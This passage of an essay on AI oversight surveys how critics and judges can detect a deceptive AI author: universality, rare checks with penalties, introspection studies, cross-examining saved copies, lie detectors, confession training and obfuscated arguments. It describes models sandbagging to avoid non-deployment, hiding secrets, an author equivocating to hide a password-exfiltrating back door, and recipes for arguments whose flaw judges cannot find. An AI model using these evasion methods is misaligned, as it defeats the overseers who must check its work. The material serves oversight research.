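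Most specialists trusted the curves anyway. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, cites an argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes that a weakness of this kind would have had to go unnoticed by public researchers for many years. But the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit a free choice among 2⁷⁰ seeds if a certain hypothetical class of weak curves existed. Nobody could rule this out by studying the seeds, just as nobody can tell by looking at Arbital's random strings whether someone computed them from a secret.

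The best available clue was a story from the author's side that the NSA's Jerry Solinas had made the seeds in 1997 by hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and had later forgotten the exact words. In 2023, Valsorda announced a bounty for anyone who could find the original sentences.

In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning this story. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model solved it in less than half an hour. The seeds came not from a joke but from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that takes its starting value from the computer's clock. The NSA's program took 20 bytes at a time, tried them as a seed and moved on if the resulting curve was unsuitable. The seed for the widely used curve P-256 was the 1,842nd that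 the program tried after starting at 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. Valsorda confirmed the result by writing his own version of the program.

This cleared the NSA because it left so little room for choice. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable seeds that followed. That makes about a billion options, or 2³⁰, and the suspected attack needed about a trillion times as many. Valsorda found no good explanation for why the program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, but his allowance of 16 seeds more than covers the difference.

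Nobody in this case seems to have been trying to deceive anyone, so it shows how hard it can be to clear an honest author, but not how often critics catch dishonest ones. The explanation was honest but wrong, and searchers who relied on it looked for sentences that didn't exist. Claude may have benefited from not hearing it, which is a reason to let a critic examine work before reading the author's account of how it came about.

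The reconstruction also depended on luck. A seed is 160 bits long, so if Solinas had followed better practice and used a good source of randomness, nobody could have reproduced the seeds from a guess about the procedure, and the NSA would have had no way to prove its innocence. The NSA could have avoided the problem by announcing in advance exactly how it would generate the seeds, with no free choices left to make. An AI author could do something similar by committing to its procedure before it starts and logging its steps somewhere it can't edit.

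### An overseer that knows everything the author knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano responds to the problem of informed oversight by trying to define an overseer that would meet his condition. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, explains the basic idea as an agent that "knows everything that any other agent could know". No fixed overseer can know that much, because someone can always build a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore lets the overseer grow with the computation it oversees.

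Let C be any computation, such as an author writing a plan, and let S be the overseer matched to it. People find out what S believes by asking it. They can't rely on asking C, which might lie or might not use language at all, so they infer its beliefs from what it does. For example, a chess program's moves suggest which positions it rates as winning. There are many reasonable ways to make such inferences, and S has to do well against all of them.

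Doing well means that someone who trusts the overseer would have no reason to change their mind after learning what C believes. Write E_S[X] for the overseer's estimate of some quantity X, and E for the expectations of the people deciding whether to trust it. Let Φ be any simple fact about the beliefs of S and C. The overseer *dominates* C if, for every bounded quantity X and every such fact Φ,

E[X | Φ] = E[E_S[X] | Φ].

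S is *ascription universal* if it dominates C for every computation C and every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C.

For example, suppose the overseer puts the chance that a program contains a back door at 2%. The developers then learn that the author's behaviour makes sense only if the author is 99% sure that there is a back door. If they trust the overseer in Christiano's sense, they stay at 2%, because they believe that it has already considered whatever made the author so sure. If they would raise their estimate, the overseer doesn't dominate the author. This is the same condition as in the informed oversight problem, but from the point of view of the people relying on the overseer.

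In the discussion below the essay, the stated aim is an overseer whose budget is larger than the author's by some constant factor. That makes the two close to equal in capability, but the practical versions give the overseer access to far more than the author's finished work. In one version, AI debaters train jointly with the author and share its weights and internal activations throughout. The definition therefore doesn't show that an equally capable critic can detect deception without such access.

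Christiano first explains how such an overseer might work in an easy case. Suppose a program has learned from past data that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying, and it combines rules like this to answer questions. An overseer with the same data can see that the rule fits, come to believe it, and follow the program's deductions one by one.

Reasoning that no person would use is much harder to oversee. Christiano imagines a program that predicts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints and reading off one cell. The other cells may represent accurate beliefs about the world, but nobody has labelled them, so the overseer has to work out what each row stands for. Christiano hopes this isn't much harder than finding the program, but calls his reasoning speculative.

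He also doubts that any of the practical schemes he lists would be universal without further ideas. Christiano and colleagues later added that training may give a model knowledge that its overseers could acquire only with far more computing than the training took.

Critics object that the definition depends on who is judging. Christiano himself says that a debate judged by Alice can't be universal from someone else's point of view unless that person believes Alice knows everything they know. To show how strict this is, one commenter imagines that the party judging the overseer has just thought of a random number. The overseer can't know the number, so it fails the test for a reason unrelated to safety. Another commenter argues that nobody can infer an imperfectly rational agent's beliefs from its outputs without making assumptions about how it is irrational.

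The definition also guarantees only that the developers won't expect the author to trick the overseer. Christiano accepts that someone who searches through enough computations may find one that does trick the overseer. He suggests applying the definition to the whole search, so that the overseer also has to know whatever was learned from it. This matters when an author tries many flaws on a copy of the critic and submits only the one the copy misses. A critic that sees the submission but not the failed attempts lacks the author's most useful knowledge.

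### Rare checks with large penalties

Saunders takes a different approach, which he calls improbable oversight. It leaves the author's advantage in place and tries to deter the author from using it. As long as B has some chance of catching a forbidden action, it can make up for a low chance with a large penalty. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment should grow as it becomes less certain.

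Suppose cheating gains the author g if B misses it and costs L if B catches it, and B catches it with probability p. The author expects (1 − p)g − pL, which is negative if

L > g(1 − p)/p.

In the plagiarism example, suppose the library has 10,000 books and B reads ten of them at random. If the author copied from one book, B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching it, so the penalty has to be more than 999 times the gain to deter copying. The single reviewer of the vault camera has a 3% chance of catching the deception, so a penalty a little over 32 times the gain is enough. For the oracle with a 40-bit secret, B can guess one z at random and check it, but the penalty has to be more than a trillion times the gain.

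In theory this solves the problem for any author that knows it is cheating, cares about its expected reward and understands the rule. A model that learns only from experience may not understand it. If it cheats 1,000 times with a 1 in 1,000 chance of detection each time, there is a 37% chance that it is never caught, and all its experience will then favour cheating.

Saunders acknowledges several other problems, starting with authors that aren't sure whether they are cheating. Suppose an author can write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post, and in either case has a 5% chance of unknowingly repeating someone else's writing. With the blog post, the repeated passage would match one book in the library, and the expected penalty is about a twentieth of g. With Shakespeare, it might match a hundred books, and B's ten would include at least one of them almost 10% of the time. The expected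 penalty is then nearly five times g, so the author picks the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable.

The same calculation gives the author a reason to make its work harder to check. If the author might be doing something forbidden, it will prefer to do it in a way B is unlikely to detect. Saunders expects this still wouldn't lead the author to break rules knowingly, but it would make the checks less effective over time.

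B also has to know the probability of detection, or at least a lower bound on it. If B sets the penalty at 999 times the gain but the real chance of detection is 1 in 10,000, the author can expect to keep about 90% of the gain from cheating. The probability is hardest to estimate for a trick that nobody has thought of. False alarms are just as serious, because if the critic wrongly accuses honest work once in 1,000 times, an honest author would lose on average about as much as cheating could gain. Saunders notes a related danger, which is that if B draws its hints at random from all possible messages, some might persuade it that safe work is forbidden.

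The penalties developers can impose are also limited. They can retrain a model or stop using it, but they can't make either penalty a thousand times more severe. A small chance of detection will not deter an author that wants one successful back door more than anything it could lose. To deter such an author, developers have to raise the chance of detection.

They might do that by rewarding the author for revealing its secrets, as Saunders proposes in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The author receives one reward for its action, which B scores before reading the author's explanation, and another for telling B something new. In the vault example, an operator that uses vulnerability 9 and then explains it receives both rewards. B then knows to check for number 9, so neither the trick nor the explanation earns a reward again. Each task is a separate episode in training,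 so the author gains nothing by saving the explanation for later. B learns all the vulnerabilities after giving at most a hundred rewards for explanations.

Saunders warns that this makes training harder, because the author gets a high reward for each kind of explanation only once. There may also be a period in which the author can already carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well enough for B to recognise it next time, and nobody would be able to tell. The approach also doesn't help if B can't use the explanation of one deception to detect the next. In the oracle model, a cheating author can confess to every z it has used, and B will be no better at finding the next one.

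## What questioning the author can bring out

Saunders's last proposal rewards an author for explaining what it did, so it works only if the author can explain it. Whether a language model can explain a plan it made depends on where the plan is.

### Where a plan can be

The author may have written its plan in its reasoning trace or in notes to itself. It may instead hold the plan only in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Or there may be no plan in either place, only a tendency in the weights to act a certain way in certain situations. An author that weakens safety code because of such a tendency may never have represented the idea of weakening it.

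In a standard transformer, the design behind most current language models, the activations depend only on the weights and the text so far. A critic that is a copy of the author already has the weights. If developers give it exactly the text the author had and add a question at the end, it recomputes what the author computed, including anything the author never wrote down. Developers can therefore question an author long after it has finished, as long as they have saved the weights and the text. A copy that starts with its own instructions and receives the transcript as a document to review will have different activations, and has to interpret the transcript much as any other reader would.

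A different model doesn't compute the author's activations, even if it has all the text. The author might therefore have an advantage over such a model in describing itself.

### Do models know themselves better than other models do?

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as having strict privileged access to a quantity if the model can reliably work it out from its own internal states but an observer who knows only the model's input and output can't. The paper compares this to hunger, which a person feels directly and others have to infer.

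In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by training two models, M1 and M2, on the same facts about how M1 behaves, then asking both to predict M1's behaviour on new tasks. If M1 predicts better, it is probably using information that those facts don't contain.

In one task, M1 has to give the second character of the answer it would produce if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If it would answer "Fuji", the right prediction is "u". The models could not reason in writing first, and before training they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. After 30,000 training examples, Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it, at 49.4% compared with 36.6%.

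Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could do this by working out its answer as usual and then picking out the second letter, a mechanism they call self-simulation. This would explain why the models failed to predict anything about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. A critic would find it more useful to predict whether a model will abandon an answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", but Llama had no advantage in predicting this about itself. It was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

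Song and colleagues, in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), object that M1 and M2 differ in their training data and design, so M1 might predict itself better without introspecting. They asked models with no extra training whether sentences were grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

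*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song and colleagues, 2025) found much the same for sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. According to Aoki and colleagues' summary, a model that had written a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and other models could guess the temperature just as well from the same text. This result counts against introspection less than it seems to, because temperature acts on the network's output and is not stored in its weights or activations, so a model can only infer it from the text it has produced.

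The strongest positive results are in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025). In one task, a model answers a multiple-choice question that ends with a hint such as "Hint: A", and an explainer model predicts whether and how the answer would change without the hint. When the answers came from Qwen3-8B, a trained Qwen3-8B explainer was exactly right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that removing the hint would change the answer.

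In another of their tasks, an explainer receives a pattern of activations from Llama-3.1-8B and describes the text that produces it. Llama-3.1-8B did this better than Qwen3-8B and, on most measures, better than a Llama model nearly nine times its size. But Llama-3-8B, an earlier release, did just as well. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the explainer's activations are to the target's. A copy's activations are identical to the author's, so a copy should do as well as the author on this task.

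Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage on more varied questions. They studied odd behaviour that models show on ordinary prompts. For example, when Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min), it misstated the range of its output in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it did so in only 1 of 30, so the names had misled it. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how such edits would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the effects on the other as well as the other did itself.

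In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own explanation is slightly more useful for predicting its answers than an unrelated model's. They asked 18 models to make and explain judgments, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Other models then predicted what each model would say about a similar case. With the model's explanation, they made 11% to 37% fewer errors. An explanation by an unrelated model that had given the same answer provided roughly 88% to 95% of that benefit, a gap of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

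These results weaken the premise that an author has special insight into itself, which is part of what makes A1 plausible, but they leave most of A1 intact. The author's main advantage is that it has read its own notes and seen its own experiments. Where models do have privileged access to themselves, it seems to come from their weights, which a copy shares. An unrelated critic can often compensate for lacking that access by running the author on an edited input and observing what it does. None of these experiments involved a model concealing a plan.

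### Noticing a planted thought

A plan that the author never wrote down would have to be in its activations, so it matters whether a model can report on its activations. Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The experimenter tells the model that someone may inject a concept into its activations, adds the pattern for a concept such as "all caps" in some trials, and asks whether the model notices anything. The concept appears nowhere in the text, so the model can't find it by reading.

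Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 passed this test in about 20% of trials and almost never reported an injection when there was none, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). Lindsey warns that the models may have made up other details in their replies. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen and Llama models, which often noticed an injection but named the wrong concept. A critic that learned only that the author was thinking about something unusual would still have to search all of the work.

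A denial is even less informative. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) studied a Qwen model that by default denied that any concept had been injected, although its internal layers carried a clear signal of the injection. After reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported 39.9% of injections, up from 0.3%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected then carried 1.05 bits of information, out of a possible 3.2 or so if the nine were equally common.

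Training helps more than prompting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites an experiment in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5% and correct naming to 71.2%, on concepts absent from the training data. But in all these experiments, someone else planted the thought and the model had no reason to hide it.

### Cross-examining a saved copy

A critic can also question an author about its work, which requires no insight into its own mind. *Writeup* describes a method for this that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed at OpenAI in 2019. They had people debate physics puzzles before a judge who found the puzzles confusing, with one debater defending a wrong answer. The dishonest debaters kept avoiding refutation by using ambiguous terms. One of them argued that when trapped air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so the tub overflows.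 The claim about displacement is true if "the iceberg" means only the remaining ice, but the overflow follows only if it means the ice and the air together. Whichever step the opponent attacked, the debater used the meaning that made that step true.

Their remedy is to save a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy and quote its answers to the judge. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano add the essential condition that the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate later examined.

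Suppose an author writes a login module that secretly sends passwords to an outside server, and lists that server as "approved" in the module's settings. The author tells the judge, "The module sends data only to approved servers, so no passwords leave the company."

Without cross-examination, the author can wait to see what the critic objects to. If the critic says, "The module contacts a server that the company doesn't run," the author answers, "That server is on the approved list." If the critic then says, "A server can be on your list and still be outside the company," the author answers, "By approved I mean servers that the company runs." Each answer sounds reasonable by itself, and a busy judge may not notice that the author has changed the meaning of "approved."

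In cross-examination, the critic first asks the saved copy, "Does 'approved' mean on the list in the settings, or run by the company?" If the copy answers "on the list," the critic points to the outside address on that list, and the claim about passwords no longer follows. If it answers "run by the company," the critic shows the judge that the module contacts a server the company doesn't run. If different copies give different answers, the critic quotes both.

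Barnes and colleagues suggest letting a debater ask copies of its opponent the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show. If each copy is equally likely to use either of two meanings, there is a 99.8% chance that ten answers will include both. If the copies use the second meaning only 10% of the time, the chance is still 65%.

The critic in this example had already noticed the outside server, and cross-examination only stopped the author from explaining it away. Questions can also help the critic find a flaw. The critic could ask a saved copy of the author to list every server that the module contacts, then compare the list with the code. An incomplete list would show the critic where to look.

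In theory, cross-examination greatly extends what debate can settle. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect play, ordinary debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, where a "yes" answer may need an exponentially long proof.

In the argument's example, a computation takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about 1.1 trillion, and its memory is too large for the judge to read. The dishonest debater claims a false final result. Copies of this debater, saved at the start, can give a value for any bit of the memory at any step. Their most common answers together make a complete false record of the computation, though nobody writes it out. The record starts correctly and ends wrongly, so at least one step in it doesn't follow from the step before. The honest debater finds such a step by halving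 the range of steps 40 times, then shows the judge the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater gives other values for those bits, the honest debater quotes the saved copies' answers.

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that each knows what the other would answer, because they are copies. A real critic might not know which half of the record contains the error, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several practical examples, but suspected that a sufficiently evasive debater might defeat it. Barnes and Christiano later concluded that it doesn't fix the problem of obfuscated arguments.

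### Follow-up questions that test for lying

A critic can look for contradictions without holding a debate. Scientific American's *Can One Chatbot Catch Another’s Lies?* describes a method that asks a model the same question several times and has a second model group the answers by meaning. If a share pᵢ of the answers has meaning i, the "semantic entropy" is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Nine answers of "Paris" and one of "Rome" give 0.47 bits of entropy, while ten different answers give 3.3 bits. A high value suggests that the model is making its answer up. The method is meant for arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next. An author that tells the same lie ten times scores zero, as does one that gives the true answer every time.

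Asking a model directly about its conduct works badly. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of how they would behave with what they did, and found a correlation of only 0.04. The models also understated their harmful behaviour. Their answers about AI assistants in general predicted their own behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.16.

The method in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2023) follows a suspicious statement with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, as Cooney, Africa and Irving explain in *Did you lie?* (2026). A simple classifier then predicts whether the model has just lied, based on how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on each question. On lies told to achieve a goal, the method had an AUROC of 0.76, which means that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer 76% of the time. The method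 is attractive for a critic because it doesn't require knowing the truth about the original statement.

Cooney and colleagues tested the unrelated questions again, along with a method that asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads its activations as it answers. Both did fairly well when a prompt told the model to lie. They then trained models to keep a secret. One model, for example, believes that the user is a woman but says it has no information about the user's gender. Scores average the detection rates for lies and honest answers, so guessing gives 0.50. On the trained liars, the score for the unrelated questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50, and the score for the direct question fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The unrelated questions also did badly when a prompt had given the model the same secret, so training is not the only reason they failed.

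The trained models did reveal the secret in other situations. One had to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb's form depends on the speaker's gender, and it wrote the feminine "je suis allée". On questions like this, which involve the secret without asking about it, the models built on the newer of two base models used the belief in their answers or reasoning in 78% of cases.

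This suggests that a critic should give a saved copy of the author a task whose result would differ if the work contained a flaw. For example, it could ask the copy to shorten the login module and see which odd line it keeps. Cooney and colleagues trained their models to act on the secret, so a careful author would probably reveal its secret less often.

### Training models to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced a method that trains models to report their own misbehaviour. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that the model first does its task and then writes a confession, in which it lists what its answer should have achieved and reports whether the answer did. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and a model that admits to cheating keeps whatever reward the cheating earned.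 Like Saunders's proposal, this method rewards disclosure separately, but it continues to reward the model for confessing to the same trick again.

Suppose the judge accepts an honest admission with probability h and a false denial with probability d. The task reward is the same either way, so the model does better to confess whenever h is greater than d. Barak and colleagues expect that h will usually be greater. A model that cheated can show exactly how, which makes its admission easy to confirm (premise C3). If confessing also reduced the model's task reward by the equivalent of r confession rewards, h would have to exceed d by more than r.

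One test of this used a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to label sentences of other lengths "(12)" or "(18)". During training, the judge became worse at spotting such failures in the answers. But the confessions, which the same weak model judged, became more accurate, until nearly 100% were right.

The results were worse in a test that gave the model a motive to answer questions wrongly on purpose. It learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The model appeared to confess less fully after confession training than before. In most of the failures, it admitted submitting wrong answers but did not clearly say that it did so to stay below 50%. A reviewer who read that confession might take the wrong answers for honest errors. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may answer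 every question in the confession honestly and still leave out something that nobody thought to ask about.

Training a model to admit small things may also lead it to admit larger ones. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also admitted hidden objectives.

Models can also confess to things that aren't true. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers questioned models they had trained to imitate other models, some of which had hidden behaviours. One model that imitated a harmless model still confessed to specific bad goals, mostly about maximising engagement and collecting data. A judge should therefore treat a confession as a lead and check whether the work contains the flaw it describes.

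### Prepared lies, unknown reasons and shared goals

An author that expects questions can prepare a consistent story. Once it writes a false result into its notes, every copy saved later can repeat it. The critic can check each of the story's details against code, but not against an experimental run that the author has deleted.

Developers can make this harder by saving copies throughout the work. A copy saved just after the run still has the real figure in its context and hasn't seen the finished paper. If it means to lie, it has to guess which false figure the paper will contain. With 20 equally plausible figures, it would guess correctly 5% of the time. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, though, and would guess correctly more often if they all chose the most obvious figure. Binder and colleagues mention this kind of coordination as a risk of introspection, but their training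 did not clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with themselves.

An author may also give a false explanation because it doesn't know its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men. Across the models they studied, 5% to 15% of explanations misled every model that used them to predict behaviour.

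Cross-examination might not expose this, since every copy might sincerely cite the same principle. Swapping the men and the women did expose it, without relying on the model's account of itself. Karvonen and colleagues have automated experiments of this kind for one or two dollars per investigation. These experiments work even on a tendency that exists only in the weights, if the critic tries an input that triggers it. A deceptive author could defeat such an experiment by recognising it and behaving consistently.

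A saved copy of the author has its goals as well as its memories. In cross-examination, the critic therefore treats the copy as a hostile witness and can use any specific answer it gives. Confession training relies on the model wanting the reward for honesty. A deceptively aligned model wants reward only as a means to something else, so it could confess to every small fault during training and still deny the one plan it cares about. Mayne and colleagues also leave open whether a model's explanations stay informative when it has a reason to obscure them.

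*Split Personality Training* describes a way to question a model that has the author's memories but perhaps not its goals. Developers train a small add-on to the weights that gives the model a second, honest persona, and they switch it on only after the main model has finished its work. The persona therefore can't affect the main model's behaviour, so developers can make it as suspicious as they like. The persona shares most of the author's weights, so it may keep much of whatever access the author has to its own activations. But developers can train the persona only on secrets they already know about, and they need it to reveal undiscovered ones.

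## False arguments whose flaw neither side can find

Questioning can reveal only what the author knows. An author that planted a back door knows where it is, so questioning might reveal the location through a contradiction, a confession or a more honest persona. But an author can also argue for a conclusion it knows to be false without knowing which step of its argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano encountered such arguments in 2020 while testing debate with people, and called them obfuscated arguments.

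An obfuscated argument has a great many steps, and a few bad ones make it invalid. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are bad, so the honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong. This is the basis of A3, the premise that some false work contains no flaw either side can locate.

### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a statement F that both debaters know to be false. It picks another statement, A, which neither of them can settle and which is about as likely to be true as false. It then makes two claims:

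- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together, A and "if A, then F" imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims is false. If A is true, the false claim is "if A, then F". Otherwise, it is A. Neither debater knows which claim is false.

The debater can defend each claim in the same way. To defend A, it picks an uncertain statement B and claims both that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. It defends "if A, then F" with another uncertain statement, C. Exactly one of the four new claims is false, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Each further round doubles the number of claims, but still only one is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks ten at random has less than a 1% chance of finding the false one.

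A judge would be suspicious if A were about a digit of π that nobody has computed, because that has nothing to do with F. Barnes and Christiano therefore describe a version for ordinary subjects. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong. The subclaim has to sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that it can easily defend a false conclusion.

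As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this worked for every physics question they had been studying, including those about the floating iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. At the early branches of these arguments, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easier way to find it than going through every step. The judges were online workers who had passed a short test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

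This evidence is suggestive and comes from a small group of people. When asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the researchers said they had not tested this systematically. They added that people may not be naturally good at building such arguments. If so, the experiments would understate what a model could do.

An expert can know a conclusion is false and still be unable to refute the argument for it, because experts often know the answer from a shorter argument. For example, a physicist knows that a floating iceberg displaces its own weight in water and that the air trapped in it weighs almost nothing, so letting the air out hardly changes the water level. This settles the question but doesn't show which of the hundred statements about pressures and volumes in a false argument is wrong.

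### What the judge sees

An honest argument can look much like a false one to the judge. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 steps. The debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably too much to ask. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps can be only 74% sure that all of them are right, and only 5% sure with 300 steps.

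Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a complicated argument, with one debater saying that a flaw is unlikely enough for the judge to trust it and the other saying that there is probably a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks is correct if the argument is honest, and almost every step is correct if it is obfuscated.

Suppose the judge initially thinks an argument with 1,024 steps is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false step. Checking ten random steps and finding them all correct raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to 50.2%. To become 95% sure, the judge has to check about 95% of the steps.

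Barnes and Christiano considered whether obfuscated arguments can be recognized in some other way. Such arguments differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its real belief, but so do many honest arguments, because an honest debater has to replace its intuitions with steps the judge can follow. A commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. The reply was that this is the obvious next step, but that the debater's reasons may be hard to explain to the judge. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that a certain approach will get messy, but a judge who hasn't solved any can't check that feeling.

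To avoid being misled by a hidden flaw, the judge can always reject every long argument that one bad step would invalidate. Theorists call a procedure sound if a false answer loses to a good critic, and complete if an honest author with a true answer can win. Rejecting all fragile arguments is sound but far from complete. Developers would also lose much of the work they most want from a capable model, which is work whose justification is too long for people to check.

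### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Barnes and Christiano use it in a simple example where an honest debater argues that the number is composite and a dishonest one argues that it is prime.

The honest debater can prove its answer without knowing the factors. For example, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by an odd prime n always leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 89 and 97. A computer can run a test like this on a 617-digit number almost instantly. The honest debater gives the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable.

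RSA-2048 has two prime factors, and the smaller one must lie below the number's square root. The dishonest debater picks a number X so that the smaller factor is equally likely to be above or below it. The debater then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none between X and the square root.

If the number were 8,633 and X were 50, the critic would find 89 and object to the claim about the upper range. With RSA-2048, the critic knows that one of the claims is false but can't say which. If it could reliably say which for any X, it could find the factor by repeatedly halving the range, which would take about a thousand answers. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules, it can at least state exactly what it knows, though this doesn't show the judge a flaw. It gives the first claim a 50% chance of being true, and the second claim no chance if the first is true.

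The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming that some step must be wrong without knowing which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate in practice. The honest debater might convince the judge that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it, so failing to find an error is stronger evidence for the honest proof than for the dishonest argument. They expect obfuscated arguments on other subjects to be harder to tell apart from honest ones, and note that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

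The example works only if neither debater can factor RSA-2048, which is less certain than it was in 2020. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor the 896-bit number RSA-896 in September 2026, but describes RSA-2048 as still out of reach for ordinary computers. In November, Google DeepMind's agents found a cheaper way to factor 1024-bit keys, but *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes keys of 2048 bits or more as still secure. At the end of that month, Germany's cybersecurity agency was reviewing a claim that someone had cracked RSA-2048. *BSI Reviews Unproven RSA-2048 Cracking Claim* (Paganini, 2026) reports that there was no public evidence for it.

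On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

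Neither statement names an algorithm. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that RSA might be fine for now. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, was more pessimistic. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) reports that Prince said Cloudflare had received a briefing, and that he advised people to assume RSA is affected too. As of 5 December 2026, nobody is publicly known to have factored RSA-2048, but outsiders can't tell whether an unreleased model could.

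If both debaters could factor quickly, the critic would point to the false claim, and the dishonest debater would need a different problem that neither side can solve. If only the dishonest debater could factor quickly, it would know which claim was false while the critic didn't, which would make this a case of private knowledge rather than an obfuscated argument.

### What real debaters can settle

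The earlier theorems about debate avoid this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power, so a debater would factor RSA-2048 and win. Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have such power, but they hoped a model could represent a problem cleverly enough to find the important part of a huge argument without going through the rest. They came to think this was too optimistic.

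| Procedure | Debaters' computing power | Conclusions the judge can trust |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Unlimited | PSPACE: anything a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| Debate with cross-examination | Unlimited | NEXP: also includes answers whose proofs may be exponentially long |
| Debate with or without cross-examination | Polynomial | MA: answers with a proof short enough to write out and check in full, with a small chance of error |

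MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a wizard who writes a proof and a king who has limited time to check it and may toss coins. It appears to be much smaller than the other classes. If the debaters can handle only arguments that they could write out in full, they might as well write them out. Barnes and Christiano suggest that a model trained to imitate a human checker could then check every step, without a debate.

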